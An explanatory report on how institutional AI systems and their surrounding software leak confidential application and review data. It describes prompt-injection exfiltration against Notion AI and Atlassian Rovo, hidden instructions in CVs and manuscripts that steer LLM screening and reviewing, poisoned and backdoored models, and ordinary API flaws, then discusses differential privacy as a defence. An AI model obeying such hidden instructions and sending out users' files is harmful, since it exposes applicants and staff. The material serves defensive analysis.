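Notion asked the recruiter whether to trust the outside site, but refusing made no difference because Notion had already saved the edit and the browser had already requested the image. The data leaked in the test included salary expectations, feedback on candidates, details of the role and the company's diversity hiring goals. In a real case, one applicant could obtain the employer's notes on all the other applicants.

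PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that receives such reports on behalf of software makers. The report was closed as "not applicable" five days later. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January, and Notion told PromptArmor the same day that HackerOne's staff had dealt with the report before Notion's own team saw it. By that night, Notion had a fix in place for the assistant's edits to documents. PromptArmor had also found that Notion's email assistant could leak data through images in drafts, though that assistant seemed to read only the pages a user had mentioned.

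The test was mainly about how the data got out. Notion scans uploaded files for malicious content, but PromptArmor did not measure how often a doctored CV would get past the scan.

### Two routes into Atlassian's assistant

Atlassian sells Jira, which organisations use to track tasks, and Confluence, which holds their internal documents. Its assistant, Rovo, can search both, as well as connected services such as Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. In August 2026, two security firms described different ways to make Rovo send out what it found.

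PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that starts with an uploaded file, as in the Notion case. A user gives Rovo a document containing hidden text and asks it to organise Jira tasks. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to an address on the attacker's site, and opens that address itself without needing anyone's approval. A user who returns to the chat sees suggested updates but no sign of the theft.

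The attack worked even when the organisation had switched off web search for Rovo. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but not from opening web addresses, so an administrator could reasonably have believed that Rovo could no longer send files out.

PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It followed up twice, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August with the flaw still open. The Hacker News (2026) found no update three days later and could not confirm whether Atlassian has fixed the flaw since. It also objects to PromptArmor's description of the attack as "zero-click", because the user still has to upload the file and ask for something.

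Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes an attack that uses a web link instead of a file. The link opened Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, with a prompt already filled in, and Rovo ran the prompt as soon as a signed-in user clicked the link. Rovo could then search the user's files and send the results to the attacker. According to The Hacker News, a test of the attack obtained a private access key from a Confluence page. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026.

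| Demonstration | How the attacker's instructions arrived | What the user did | What leaked | How it got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notion, September 2025 | Hidden text in a PDF | Asked for a summary | Client names and revenue | A web search |
| Notion, January 2026 | Hidden text in a CV | Asked for help with a hiring tracker | Notes on candidates, salary expectations | An image in the tracker |
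| Rovo, file | Hidden text in a document | Asked for help organising tasks | Tasks and internal documents | A web address that Rovo opened |
| Rovo, link | A prompt inside a link | Clicked the link | Internal documents, including an access key | A web address that Rovo opened |

PromptArmor and Varonis both sell security services, so they have an interest in making such flaws sound alarming. Notion and Atlassian nevertheless confirmed two of the flaws by fixing them. PromptArmor's account is the only evidence for the attack on Rovo through a file.

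In both Rovo attacks, the assistant read only what the user was allowed to read. The Hacker News points out that the attacks therefore exposed only the files one person could open, rather than the whole organisation's. This limit would give little protection in a grants office or an HR department, where one employee can often open every application in a round.

Varonis adds that an assistant can leak data without any direct connection to the internet. In SearchLeak, another attack it describes, the data left through trusted services and the user's browser. An institution that has cut its assistant off from the web still needs to check what the browser does with the answers.

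### What the research office's assistant could leak

The research office's assistant would meet all three conditions if its answers could display images. The office would be safer if its assistant could produce only plain text.

Suppose a rival hides instructions in a proposal on battery recycling. Months later, a staff member asks the assistant about battery research. It retrieves ten passages, including one with the hidden instructions and some from the chemist's proposal. The two proposals are about the same subject, so the rival didn't have to do anything else to get them into the same prompt. If the model follows the instructions, it could send out the other nine passages, about 2,250 words in total.

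This attack could easily fail, because the instructions work only if the search returns the passage that contains them, one of perhaps 40 in the rival's proposal. In the Notion and Rovo tests, the user gave the assistant the whole file, which made the model much more likely to read the hidden text.

An agent could leak much more than an assistant that answers from a single search. If the office let its software open files and run further searches, the same instructions could lead it to collect all 40 passages of the chemist's proposal, or other proposals on the subject. The staff member has permission to read them all, so an object-level access check would approve each request.

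### How often real CVs contain hidden text

Applicants do hide text in their files, though apparently for a different purpose. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruiting software company that took part in the research. The CVs came from two sources:

| | hireEZ's candidate-matching product | Employers' applicant-tracking systems |
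|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| CVs examined | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| CVs flagged for hidden text | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Share of flagged CVs with no explicit instruction | 90.5% | 95.7% |

The researchers built two detectors. The *Hybrid Cascade Detector* (HCD) first looks for text that a person could not see, such as text that is tiny or almost the same colour as the page. It then passes only the suspicious excerpts to a language model, which judges whether someone hid them on purpose. The *Visual Discrepancy Analyzer* (VDA) gives a model the extracted text and pictures of the pages, and prompts it to identify anything in the text that is missing from the pictures.

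Both detectors produced results for 62,029 CVs, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. All 100 sampled CVs that both detectors had flagged contained deliberately hidden text. The detectors were much less reliable when only one of them flagged a CV. HCD was right in 60 of 100 such cases and VDA in 41 of 85. The false alarms included decorative text and the remains of watermarks, and VDA sometimes flagged visible text as hidden. Overall, 86% of HCD's detections and 93% of VDA's were correct. HCD took 1.35 seconds and cost about a hundredth of a cent per CV, compared with 25 seconds and 1.3 cents for VDA, so the researchers used HCD for the full count.

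Zhang and colleagues describe their 1% figure as a lower bound, because HCD must have missed some cases. But HCD also raised false alarms, which outnumbered its known misses on the CVs that both detectors processed. The hand checks imply about 724 real cases among those CVs, or 1.2%, compared with the 793 that HCD flagged. The researchers also checked 100 CVs that neither detector had flagged and found no hidden text. A sample that small cannot rule out hidden text in 2% or 3% of unflagged CVs, which would mean more missed cases than detected ones. The true figure could therefore be somewhat below 1% or well above it.

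Most of the hidden text consisted of skills, qualifications or phrases copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection" and count it as prompt injection. The narrower definition used here excludes most of these CVs because their hidden text contains no instructions. Zhang and colleagues' percentages imply that about 140 of the CVs, or roughly one in 1,400, contained explicit instructions.

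The keyword trick is older than AI screening. In the applicant-tracking data, between 0.6% and 0.8% of CVs had hidden text from 2019 to 2023, when many employers used simpler software that matched keywords. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of being caught caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation. The number of affected CVs at hireEZ kept growing because the total number of CVs grew faster than the rate fell. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports a sevenfold increase between July 2024 and November 2025, which could wrongly suggest that a growing share of applicants were hiding text in their CVs.

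Some applicants may not have known about the hidden text. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that they may have used templates that already contained it, and that the team does not assume bad intent.

The examples of hidden text that Zhang and colleagues give are all meant to get the applicant a better result, not to obtain other people's files. But the researchers sorted the instructions by technique rather than aim, so their figures cannot rule out attempts at theft.

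General-purpose detectors did poorly on these CVs. In a test on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text, two general-purpose detectors found only 7% and 5% of the cases. A third found 87% but also flagged more than 9,000 harmless CVs. The comparison somewhat favours the two new detectors, because the 100 cases were ones that both of them had already flagged. Still, the general-purpose detectors look for suspicious wording, and a hidden list of programming languages is worded like any other list of skills. They might do better against an attempt to steal other files, which would have to include instructions.

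### Whether hidden instructions change decisions

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone, partly to avoid harming real applicants, but experiments with invented candidates show that it can. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten CVs for an IT support job. When all ten candidates had the same experience, an instruction in one CV to prefer that candidate raised it by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o mini. A sentence that merely praised the candidate worked as well as an instruction on DeepSeek-V3.2, but had little effect on GPT-4o mini.

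The advantage shrank as more candidates used the instruction, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it almost disappeared once about eight of the ten used it. In another test, half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. A less experienced candidate whose CV contained the instruction gained an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, enough to overtake most of the more experienced candidates. The tests used older models to rank very simple CVs for a single job, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

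A human reviewer may not catch the problem. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) gave three invented CVs for a data science job to two versions of Qwen 3, a freely downloadable model. Both versions recommended a candidate with a relevant doctorate, but with hidden text added, both recommended a supermarket cashier with only basic technical skills. The standard version's recommendation cited experience he didn't have, which a recruiter could have spotted by reading his CV. The version that reasons before it answers gave a more plausible reason, that a native German speaker would fit in better. But when the hidden instructions were more convoluted, its recommendation included a phrase that revealed the manipulation. Wirth tried only a few examples and did not measure how often each outcome occurs.

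Some authors have already hidden instructions in real academic manuscripts, according to a *Nature* report cited in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). Zhu and colleagues tested this on 1,441 papers from two AI conferences, using GPT-5-mini as the reviewer. General instructions to be positive raised the ratings only slightly. Instructions aimed at particular parts of the review form had a much larger effect, changing both the rating and the weaknesses the model listed.

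These experiments are about fairness, but a thief would also need to steer the model first. Whether a submitted file can steer a model through several further steps, such as searching for files and opening a web address, depends more on the product. The evidence for that comes from the Notion and Rovo tests.

### From demonstration to actual theft

Researchers have shown that a CV can make a real product send out a hiring file, and real applicants do hide text in their CVs. It is much less clear whether anyone has combined the two to steal applicants' files. The Hacker News notes that neither report on Rovo gives evidence of an attack on a real organisation, but that this doesn't prove there were none.

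Such a theft could be hard to notice. The person using the assistant gets a normal answer, the files stay where they were, and the clearest record of what leaked is on the attacker's server. If the institution logs outgoing requests, someone who checks the logs might find one to an unfamiliar site. An applicant who tried this would risk being identified, because the doctored file stays in the institution's records under the applicant's name. A thief could avoid that by applying under a false name.

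Criminals also have other ways to use an institution's AI tools. In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of its internal AI tools to help take over two developers' systems. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the hackers first got in by infecting engineers' computers. One engineer had downloaded a compromised programming tool. Another, who was looking for a new job, had several interviews with a fake company and then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. These downloads gave the hackers access by running malicious code on the engineers' computers, and Constantin does not report that the AI tool obeyed any hidden text.

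## What have ordinary software flaws exposed?

Institutional AI systems usually sit behind ordinary websites with logins, databases and programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. Since 2025, attackers and researchers have used flaws in these parts to reach job applicants' details, reviewers' names and unpublished papers without having to trick a model.

### A missing access check

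Suppose the research office's portal numbers every proposal. The chemist signs in and opens proposal 4127, and the browser requests an address ending in "proposals/4127". Out of curiosity, the chemist changes the last digit to 6. If the portal has an object-level access check, the server finds that proposal 4126 belongs to someone else and refuses the request. Without the check, the server confirms only that the chemist has signed in, then sends the proposal.

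Security specialists call this flaw an *insecure direct object reference* or *broken object-level authorisation*. Testers can easily miss it, because the site's own pages link each applicant only to the right files. Someone who finds it can exploit it with a short program that requests every number in turn. At ten requests a second, the program would copy all 5,000 of the office's proposals in under nine minutes.

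### McHire

Many McDonald's restaurants recruit through McHire, a website where applicants talk to an AI chatbot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found a sign-in page there for Paradox.ai staff and logged in with 123456 as both the username and the password. According to SecurityWeek's *McDonald's Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications*, this made them administrators of a test restaurant, where they could read conversations between applicants and the chatbot and intervene at some stages.

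They then noticed that the API fetched each applicant's data by number. Their own application was number 64,185,742, and when they tried a lower number, they got another applicant's contact details. The API also returned a token that would have let them sign in as that applicant and read the original chat. The exposed data included home addresses and answers to personality tests, according to Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*.

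The widely reported figure of 64 million matches that record number, so it is better read as a count of records than of people. Someone who applied to several restaurants may have several records, and some record numbers may belong to tests or abandoned chats.

The researchers viewed only a tiny part of the exposed data. Paradox.ai said they viewed five chats containing candidates' information, in a statement quoted by the security news site Krebs on Security (2025). The company stressed that the system held chats and "NOT job applications", although applicants gave the chatbot much of the same information. It also said that no data had appeared online and that the system held no Social Security numbers.

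The test account had existed since 2019. Carroll and Curry reported it at 5:46 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June 2025, and the password had stopped working by 7:31. Paradox.ai had fixed both flaws by the next day. It is not clear how long the access check had been missing. Paradox.ai said its records showed that no other outsider had used the account, which nobody else had signed in to since 2019.

Several safeguards had failed to catch the problem. Paradox.ai passed two security audits in 2019, and its later penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, missed both the account and the API flaw. McDonald's required its own staff to use a separate, more secure login, but that requirement did not cover the test account. One security adviser told Communications of the ACM that default passwords often remain in place because the customer and the supplier each assume the other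 will change them.

Krebs on Security also found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's device in June 2025. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for accounts belonging to several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai said that few of the stolen passwords still worked. The report does not show that a thief used them to reach applicants' records, but the stolen passwords suggest that the weak password on the test account was not an isolated case.

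### OpenReview and ICLR

OpenReview is a website that many AI conferences use to manage peer review. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, uses it to publish anonymous submissions and reviews while the process is under way. Authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. An *area chair* oversees each paper's reviews and recommends a decision.

In November 2025, a flaw in OpenReview's API revealed those names. The most detailed explanation is *ICLR = I Can Locate Reviewer*, a post by root on a forum run by CSPaper. CSPaper offers AI reviews of papers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. OpenReview's search function listed the profiles of everyone in a chosen group, such as a conference committee. OpenReview also stored each paper's authors and reviewers as groups, with predictable names that combined the paper's number and a role. The search did not check whether the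 person asking was allowed to see a group, so anyone could enter a paper's number and "Reviewer_1" and get that reviewer's profile, even without signing in. Profiles could include email addresses, past jobs and the name of a doctoral supervisor.

ICLR learned of the flaw at 10:09 a.m. Eastern time on 27 November and immediately told OpenReview, which fixed it by 11:10. An hour later, ICLR heard that a dataset covering more than 10,000 of its submissions, 45% of the total, was already circulating. Early the next morning, its staff found that someone had posted comments on 600 papers, publicly naming the reviewers. All known public copies of the dataset were offline by 1 December, but ICLR could not retrieve private copies.

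The fix was quick, but ICLR wrote in a later retrospective that the flaw had appeared about three weeks before someone copied the data. ICLR also received reports that people may have known about the flaw and exploited it as early as 11 November. Root cites screenshots of a warning that a researcher apparently sent to OpenReview on 12 November, and says OpenReview did not reply. ICLR's accounts do not mention this warning.

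The leak led to attempts to change the results. ICLR found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. It also heard of possible collusion between authors and reviewers. The breach of confidentiality therefore also threatened the integrity of the reviews, because some scores might reflect pressure rather than a reviewer's judgement.

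ICLR could not tell which scores were affected. Reviewers often change their scores during the discussion with authors, so a higher score might reflect a good reply, a bribe or a threat. ICLR therefore restored every review and score to how it stood when the discussion began, and stopped reviewers from making further changes. It also gave each paper a new area chair, because anyone with the leaked data could identify the old one and try to influence the decision.

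ICLR's organisers considered starting again with new reviewers, but decided that this would create too much work and disrupt other conferences. The process had already involved 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people. The compromise they chose instead also erased honest changes of mind. The new area chairs had to read the discussions and judge how they would have gone if they had continued normally. ICLR gave the chairs more time and let them consult colleagues on difficult cases.

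ICLR later found that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to that in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. The finding offers some reassurance about the conference as a whole, but can't show whether a particular paper lost its place at the conference. OpenReview and ICLR banned the person who shared the names widely. ICLR also rejected the submissions of community members it found guilty of collusion or harassment.

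*Who Pays for Open Review? (2026)* also lists the computing conferences ACL, KDD and ICML as affected. The damage varied with the timing. ACL Rolling Review, which manages reviews for several conferences on language technology, had nearly finished its reviews when the flaw came to light. Its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that someone had obtained the identities of chairs on nine papers. The organisers replaced those chairs, although they had no evidence that the papers' authors were responsible. ACL threatened multi-year bans for anyone who used or shared the leaked names. ICML doubled its donation to OpenReview to help pay for more staff, security audits and rewards for people who report flaws.

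### HotCRP

HotCRP, another system for managing peer review, was breached two months after the OpenReview leak revealed people's names. On 16 January 2026, an attacker used a flaw in HotCRP's API to download about 500 unpublished papers submitted to CCS 2026, a computer-security conference.

Kohler (2026), who runs HotCRP, explained in *Security notice 202601* that the flaw let any author download other authors' documents. The attacker could not choose a particular submission, so a rival looking for one paper would have had to download many and hope it was among them. The attacker also could not change anything or see the separate records of authors, reviewers and reviews. Kohler found no sign of bulk downloads from other conferences. He did not name the attacker or say what happened to the copies.

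The flaw entered HotCRP's code on 11 October 2025, 97 days before the attack. On the day of the breach, Kohler announced a fix, and researchers at the Swiss university EPFL reported another, potentially worse flaw that could have let an attacker run programs on HotCRP's server. That flaw had been in the code for 21 months. Kohler fixed it too and did not report that anyone had exploited it.

### The College Board and Turnitin

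The College Board, an American non-profit organisation, runs the SAT, a college admissions test, and the CSS Profile, a form students use to apply for financial aid from colleges. On 26 November 2026, students began receiving password emails they had not requested. ThreatRoundup's *College Board Breach Hits Financial Aid Forms* (2026), relaying reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer, says the attackers had used AI tools to find a flaw in the sign-up page for professional accounts.

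College Board (2026) said in its 2 December update that the attackers had reached the systems for creating accounts and submitting CSS Profile applications. They could see basic account information for some users and, in some cases, start a password reset. The organisation had found no evidence that they reached its stored test scores and test content. It has not said how many people were affected or how long the attackers had access.

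The main uncertainty is whether the attackers obtained data from the financial forms. The CSS Profile and a related document service collect Social Security numbers, household income and tax documents, according to Inquisitr's *College Board suspends CSS Profile and new sign-ups after hack* (2026). Access to the system that accepts these forms does not prove that the attackers read any of them. However, ThreatRoundup also reports a breach at an outside company that stores submitted aid information. The College Board believes the two breaches are linked, and investigators have not yet established what the attackers took from that company.

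The College Board took the CSS Profile offline and stopped creating new accounts, and both were still unavailable on 2 December. It also reset passwords and added one-time codes at sign-in. It asked colleges to be flexible with applicants as aid deadlines approached.

The College Board's preliminary assessment is that the attackers used AI. A spokesperson said they may have used ARTEX or another autonomous tool (Otto, 2026, *College Board limits services as it investigates security incident*). The FBI has warned that criminals and state-linked groups have used ARTEX since at least August to break into businesses and government systems, but it has not publicly connected the tool to this breach.

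Turnitin, whose software checks student work and manuscripts for plagiarism, disclosed a breach in the same week. Caren (2026), in *Letter from Turnitin CEO Chris Caren to customers on 30 November 2026*, said that between 1 October and 23 November intruders had exploited flaws in several products, including iThenticate, which journals use to check submissions. The intruders may have obtained names and email addresses, but Turnitin had no indication that they had opened any student papers. It planned to give each affected institution more detail by 14 December. Merod (2026), in *Cybersecurity incidents expose College Board, Turnitin user data*, reported that it was unclear whether the two breaches were related.

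### Where AI was involved

McHire is the clearest example of an institutional AI system, but its chatbot did not cause the leak. The same password and missing check would have exposed applicants even if they had filled in an ordinary form. Turnitin also sells AI detection, though nothing suggests that the intruders attacked a model. The other platforms held the same kinds of material as an institutional AI system, but the only link to AI in those cases is that the College Board's attackers probably used it.

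| Platform | Role of AI | How long the flaw or access lasted | What outsiders are known to have obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| McHire | A chatbot collected the data | Test account open from 2019 to June 2025 | Five chats, viewed by researchers |
| OpenReview | None known | About three weeks | Names linked to more than 10,000 ICLR papers |
| HotCRP | None known | 97 days in the code | About 500 unpublished papers |
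| Turnitin | Some products detect AI writing | Access over nearly eight weeks | Possibly names and email addresses |
| College Board | Probably the attackers' tool | Not disclosed | Basic account details; financial documents uncertain |

If the College Board is right about the attackers' tools, AI could increase the danger even to institutions that don't use it. A program can readily search for missing access checks by changing one value in a request and testing whether the response contains someone else's data.

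### Compared with the laboratory attacks

In public incidents, ordinary software flaws have exposed more application and review material than any known attack on a model, and they also give the attacker better copies. The HotCRP attacker got about 500 complete papers. In laboratory tests on models, He and colleagues' attack extracted between a third and a half of one small document store, counting close copies. Elaasar and Lopes, also working in the laboratory, seldom recovered even a dozen words of Wikipedia text exactly from an embedding.

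Exploiting an ordinary software flaw also takes less prior knowledge than membership inference. For membership inference, an attacker must already have the record in question and often has to train many shadow models, while Carroll and Curry only had to try a lower ID number. At ten requests a second, one computer could have gone through all 64 million McHire records in about 74 days.

These comparisons involve different systems and goals, so they don't measure how likely each attack is. But they do suggest why a thief would look for an ordinary software flaw first. A rival who can download the chemist's proposal has no reason to reconstruct it from embeddings. Attacks on models become more attractive when the files are well protected but an outsider can still query the model, or when a thief has only the embeddings or the weights.

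An ordinary software flaw is usually easier to repair than a weakness in an AI system. OpenReview closed its leak in an hour. If a model has memorised a proposal, the institution may have to retrain the model, and finding out which proposals it has memorised is itself a research problem. The history of prompt injection shows that a tool such as Rovo can also remain open to attack after its makers block one route.

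### Why poisoning and inversion may go unnoticed

Ordinary flaws come to light in several ways. Carroll and Curry found the McHire flaws, someone told ICLR about the OpenReview bug, and College Board users noticed emails they hadn't requested. Misuse can also leave clear evidence. The OpenReview server logs recorded the improper requests, so ACL Rolling Review could learn that nine papers were affected. An investigator can search for such requests because asking for a reviewer's identity without the right to see it is plainly wrong.

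Attacks on models often produce no such evidence. A thief who steals embeddings can invert them on their own computer. Membership inference uses the same kinds of query as normal work, and the model answers each one correctly. To find an attack in the logs, an investigator would have to notice a pattern across many harmless-looking queries, perhaps from several accounts.

Poisoning can cause harm months after it happens, because a backdoored model may work normally until someone enters the trigger. Even if a user then sees private text in an answer, it may be hard to tell whether the text came from training data, came from a retrieved file or was made up. The institution might record the problem only as a bad answer.

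Published text can also leak information to someone with no access to a private system. *ECHO (2026)* studies whether someone could link anonymous reviews to submissions to narrow down who wrote the reviews. It tests this on reviews from F1000, a publishing platform that names its reviewers, after removing the names. Because this approach would only require reading published reviews, it would not leave requests in OpenReview's logs like those that exposed ICLR's reviewers.

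Uneven detection could greatly distort the public record. Suppose there were ten ordinary breaches and ten inversion attacks, and institutions discovered half of the breaches but only one in fifty of the inversions. These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. On average, five breaches would become public. The chance that all ten inversion attacks stayed hidden would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

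The lack of publicly reported inversion attacks is not evidence of hidden ones either, since the record would look the same if nobody had tried. Ordinary breaches can go unnoticed too. Turnitin's intruders had access for nearly eight weeks, and the McHire test account's password went unchanged for about six years. A simpler reason to expect few attacks on models is that many institutions still don't use AI to sort or score applications, and those that do may not let outsiders query it.

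Breach announcements could hide some cases even after an institution discovers the breach. An announcement usually explains how an intruder got in and which data they could reach, but not what happened to the data afterwards. If someone copied the research office's embeddings and reconstructed part of the chemist's proposal from them, the public might hear only of a stolen database. The office might even report that no proposals had been taken, if its staff did not count embeddings as copies.

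## Which defences protect records used in training?

The surest way to keep a proposal out of a model's weights is not to train on it. The research office could put its scoring criteria in the prompt of an existing model, together with the one proposal it wants assessed. If the model needs facts from past files, retrieval can supply them. The office can then check each user's permissions before a search and delete a file without retraining. But attackers can then target the document store through questions, stolen embeddings and hidden instructions. Formal privacy protection for the search can also reduce accuracy. In one test in *ScoreShield* (2026), strong protection of the similarity scores cut a model's accuracy from 57% to 42%, below its baseline of 46%.

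Retrieval is a poor substitute for training when a task depends on the whole archive. A model that predicts which proposals will fail learns from thousands of past decisions, and a prompt with ten retrieved passages cannot replace that. An office that does train a model can first remove the data it doesn't need. NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend masking, which replaces sensitive details with realistic false ones. Masking works for phone numbers and bank accounts but does little for the chemist, whose secret is the research idea itself.

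### Differential privacy

Suppose the office trained its model once with the chemist's proposal and once without it. If nobody could reliably tell the two models apart, neither would reveal much about the chemist. *Differential privacy* turns this idea into a measurable promise. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

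Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set of possible outcomes S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. The number e is about 2.718. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, no outcome is more than 2.7 times as likely with the chemist's proposal as without it, or the other way round. If both are zero, the proposal has no effect at all, and the model can learn nothing from any record.

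NIST's taxonomy (2025) describes δ as the probability that information accidentally leaks beyond what ε allows. A method that published each of the office's 5,000 proposals with a probability of 1 in 5,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0002, yet it would expose one proposal on average. Researchers therefore usually set δ well below one divided by the number of records.

The guarantee of differential privacy holds regardless of what the attacker already knows or how much computing power they have. It holds even if the weights are stolen, because nothing an attacker does with a finished model can weaken it. Hiding scores or limiting queries offers no such guarantee.

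Differential privacy protects only information that depends on a single record. An attacker could still use a warfarin-dosing model trained with differential privacy to guess a patient's genes from a relation that holds for everyone. NIST adds that differential privacy does not stop someone from copying the model, and that several researchers found it did not hide facts about whole groups in the training data.

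### How private training works

The standard method is *DP-SGD*, a modified form of ordinary training. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set out its steps:

1. The software picks a random batch of B examples and calculates a separate gradient, or proposed change to the weights, for each one.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C. If C is 1 and the chemist's gradient has a length of 5, the software divides it by 5. No example can then have more influence than the limit allows.
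3. It adds the gradients together, adds random noise to every number in the total, and divides by B.
4. It adjusts the weights with the result and starts again with a new batch.

In symbols, the noisy gradient is

(1/B) · (Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, |gᵢ|/C) + noise),

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC. Each round reveals a little more about the data, so a program called an *accountant* adds up the privacy loss over all the rounds. In practice, developers choose ε first and use the accountant to find the σ they need.

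Dividing by B reduces the noise, so private training works best with very large batches. Google's VaultGemma, a language model trained this way from the start, used batches of about 518,000 text sequences. With the same limit and σ, a batch of 500 proposals would leave about a thousand times as much noise in the average.

Privacy losses also add up over separate trainings. If the office retrains every year with ε = 2 and keeps the chemist's proposal for five years, the guarantee against someone who sees all five models weakens to ε = 10. The code is also easy to get wrong. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the library Google used for VaultGemma, warns that the parts must fit together tightly, and that existing training software makes this hard to do and to check.

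### What ε means for an attacker

For membership inference, the definition leads directly to a cap, which *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives as

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

To derive it, let S be the set of models for which the attacker answers "member". The probability that training produces a model in S is the true-positive rate if the record was in the training data and the false-positive rate if it wasn't.

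The table applies the cap to the earlier example of 100,000 candidates, 5,000 of them members, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ. The attacker wrongly identifies 95 people as members in every case.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Most members found | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 14 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 37 | 28% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 273 | 74% |
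| 8 | 99.97% | 4,998 | 98% |

At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so the formula gives a meaningless cap of 298%. The figure in the table comes from a second limit, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − false-positive rate − δ), which is also too weak to be useful.

If a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the chemist applied, differentially private training with ε = 1 means that no test on the model could raise that estimate above 73% or lower it below 27%. Without differentially private training, the estimate could reach about 99%.

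A high ε may mean only that a single (ε, δ) pair describes the protection badly, so it does not show that a successful attack exists. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from image classification. For an attack with a false-positive rate of 10%, an (ε, δ) pair of the kind published would allow a true-positive rate of 99.95%, but a full analysis of the same training run caps it at 61%. The paper also shows that a model with ε = 8 can be more private than one with ε = 6 if the two figures use different values of δ.

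The 2020 US census is a well-known case, with a reported ε of 19.61. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, calculate that at a false-positive rate of 1%, the guarantee is as strong as a pure ε of about 4.25. That caps the true-positive rate at roughly 70%, which is weak protection but far better than 19.61 suggests. A funder comparing suppliers should therefore ask for the cap at a stated false-positive rate. NIST's guide to the subject is Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*.

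### One document or one applicant

The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one "record", and the developer decides what counts as a record. NIST's glossary entry for *event-level privacy* gives a single transaction or a single row as examples. For language models, a record is often a fixed length of text. VaultGemma has ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each repeat of a sequence counts as a separate record.

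The chemist's 10,000 words would fill about 13 such sequences. Under a simple rule, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records, while δ also grows. The chemist's proposal would have a limit of ε = 26, or 52 after a resubmission with nearly the same text. Chua and colleagues note that tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, but the protection still weakens with every extra record, so people who apply often get the least protection.

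The office should protect the applicant instead, so that D and D′ differ by everything one person submitted. Chua and colleagues tested two ways to do this. One limits each person to k records and adds enough noise to mask the combined effect of all k. The other picks people rather than records for each batch, averages the gradients of each person's records, and limits the length of that average.

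They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on emails from Enron, where the typical sender had written two of the training emails and one had written 5,049. They measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With at most ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without privacy protection, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On summaries of books, with each book as the protected unit, it rose only from 25.6 to 27.0 at ε = 8 and 27.3 at ε = 1. The increase evidently depends on the text, so the office would have to measure it on its own archive.

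A joint proposal signed by five people belongs in the protected unit of each of them. If software files it only under the lead applicant, the other four have a weaker guarantee.

### Private training on poisoned data

Tramèr and colleagues point out that differential privacy protects a person's data in any dataset, including a poisoned one, because its definition covers every possible pair of datasets. If a model is trained with ε = 1, no amount of poison can raise an attacker's true-positive rate above 0.27% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At the same false-positive rate, their attack using mislabelled copies achieved a true-positive rate of 59% against an unprotected model.

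Zhang and colleagues are much less enthusiastic about private fine-tuning. It stopped their backdoored base model from leaking its customer's data, but they call it far from a practical defence. Accuracy fell steeply, and training took about one and a half times as much time and memory.

These positions are compatible, since one concerns what the mathematics guarantees and the other how well the model still works. An institution needs to know whether the accuracy losses Zhang and colleagues found are typical. They fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, the size of the office's archive, and private training works poorly on small datasets. Extraction almost stopped even at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is worthless, but the model still lost two-thirds of its accuracy. So a little noise may be enough to prevent word-for-word copying, but reducing the noise did not make their model useful again.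 Better tuning might help, though their tests don't show that it would.

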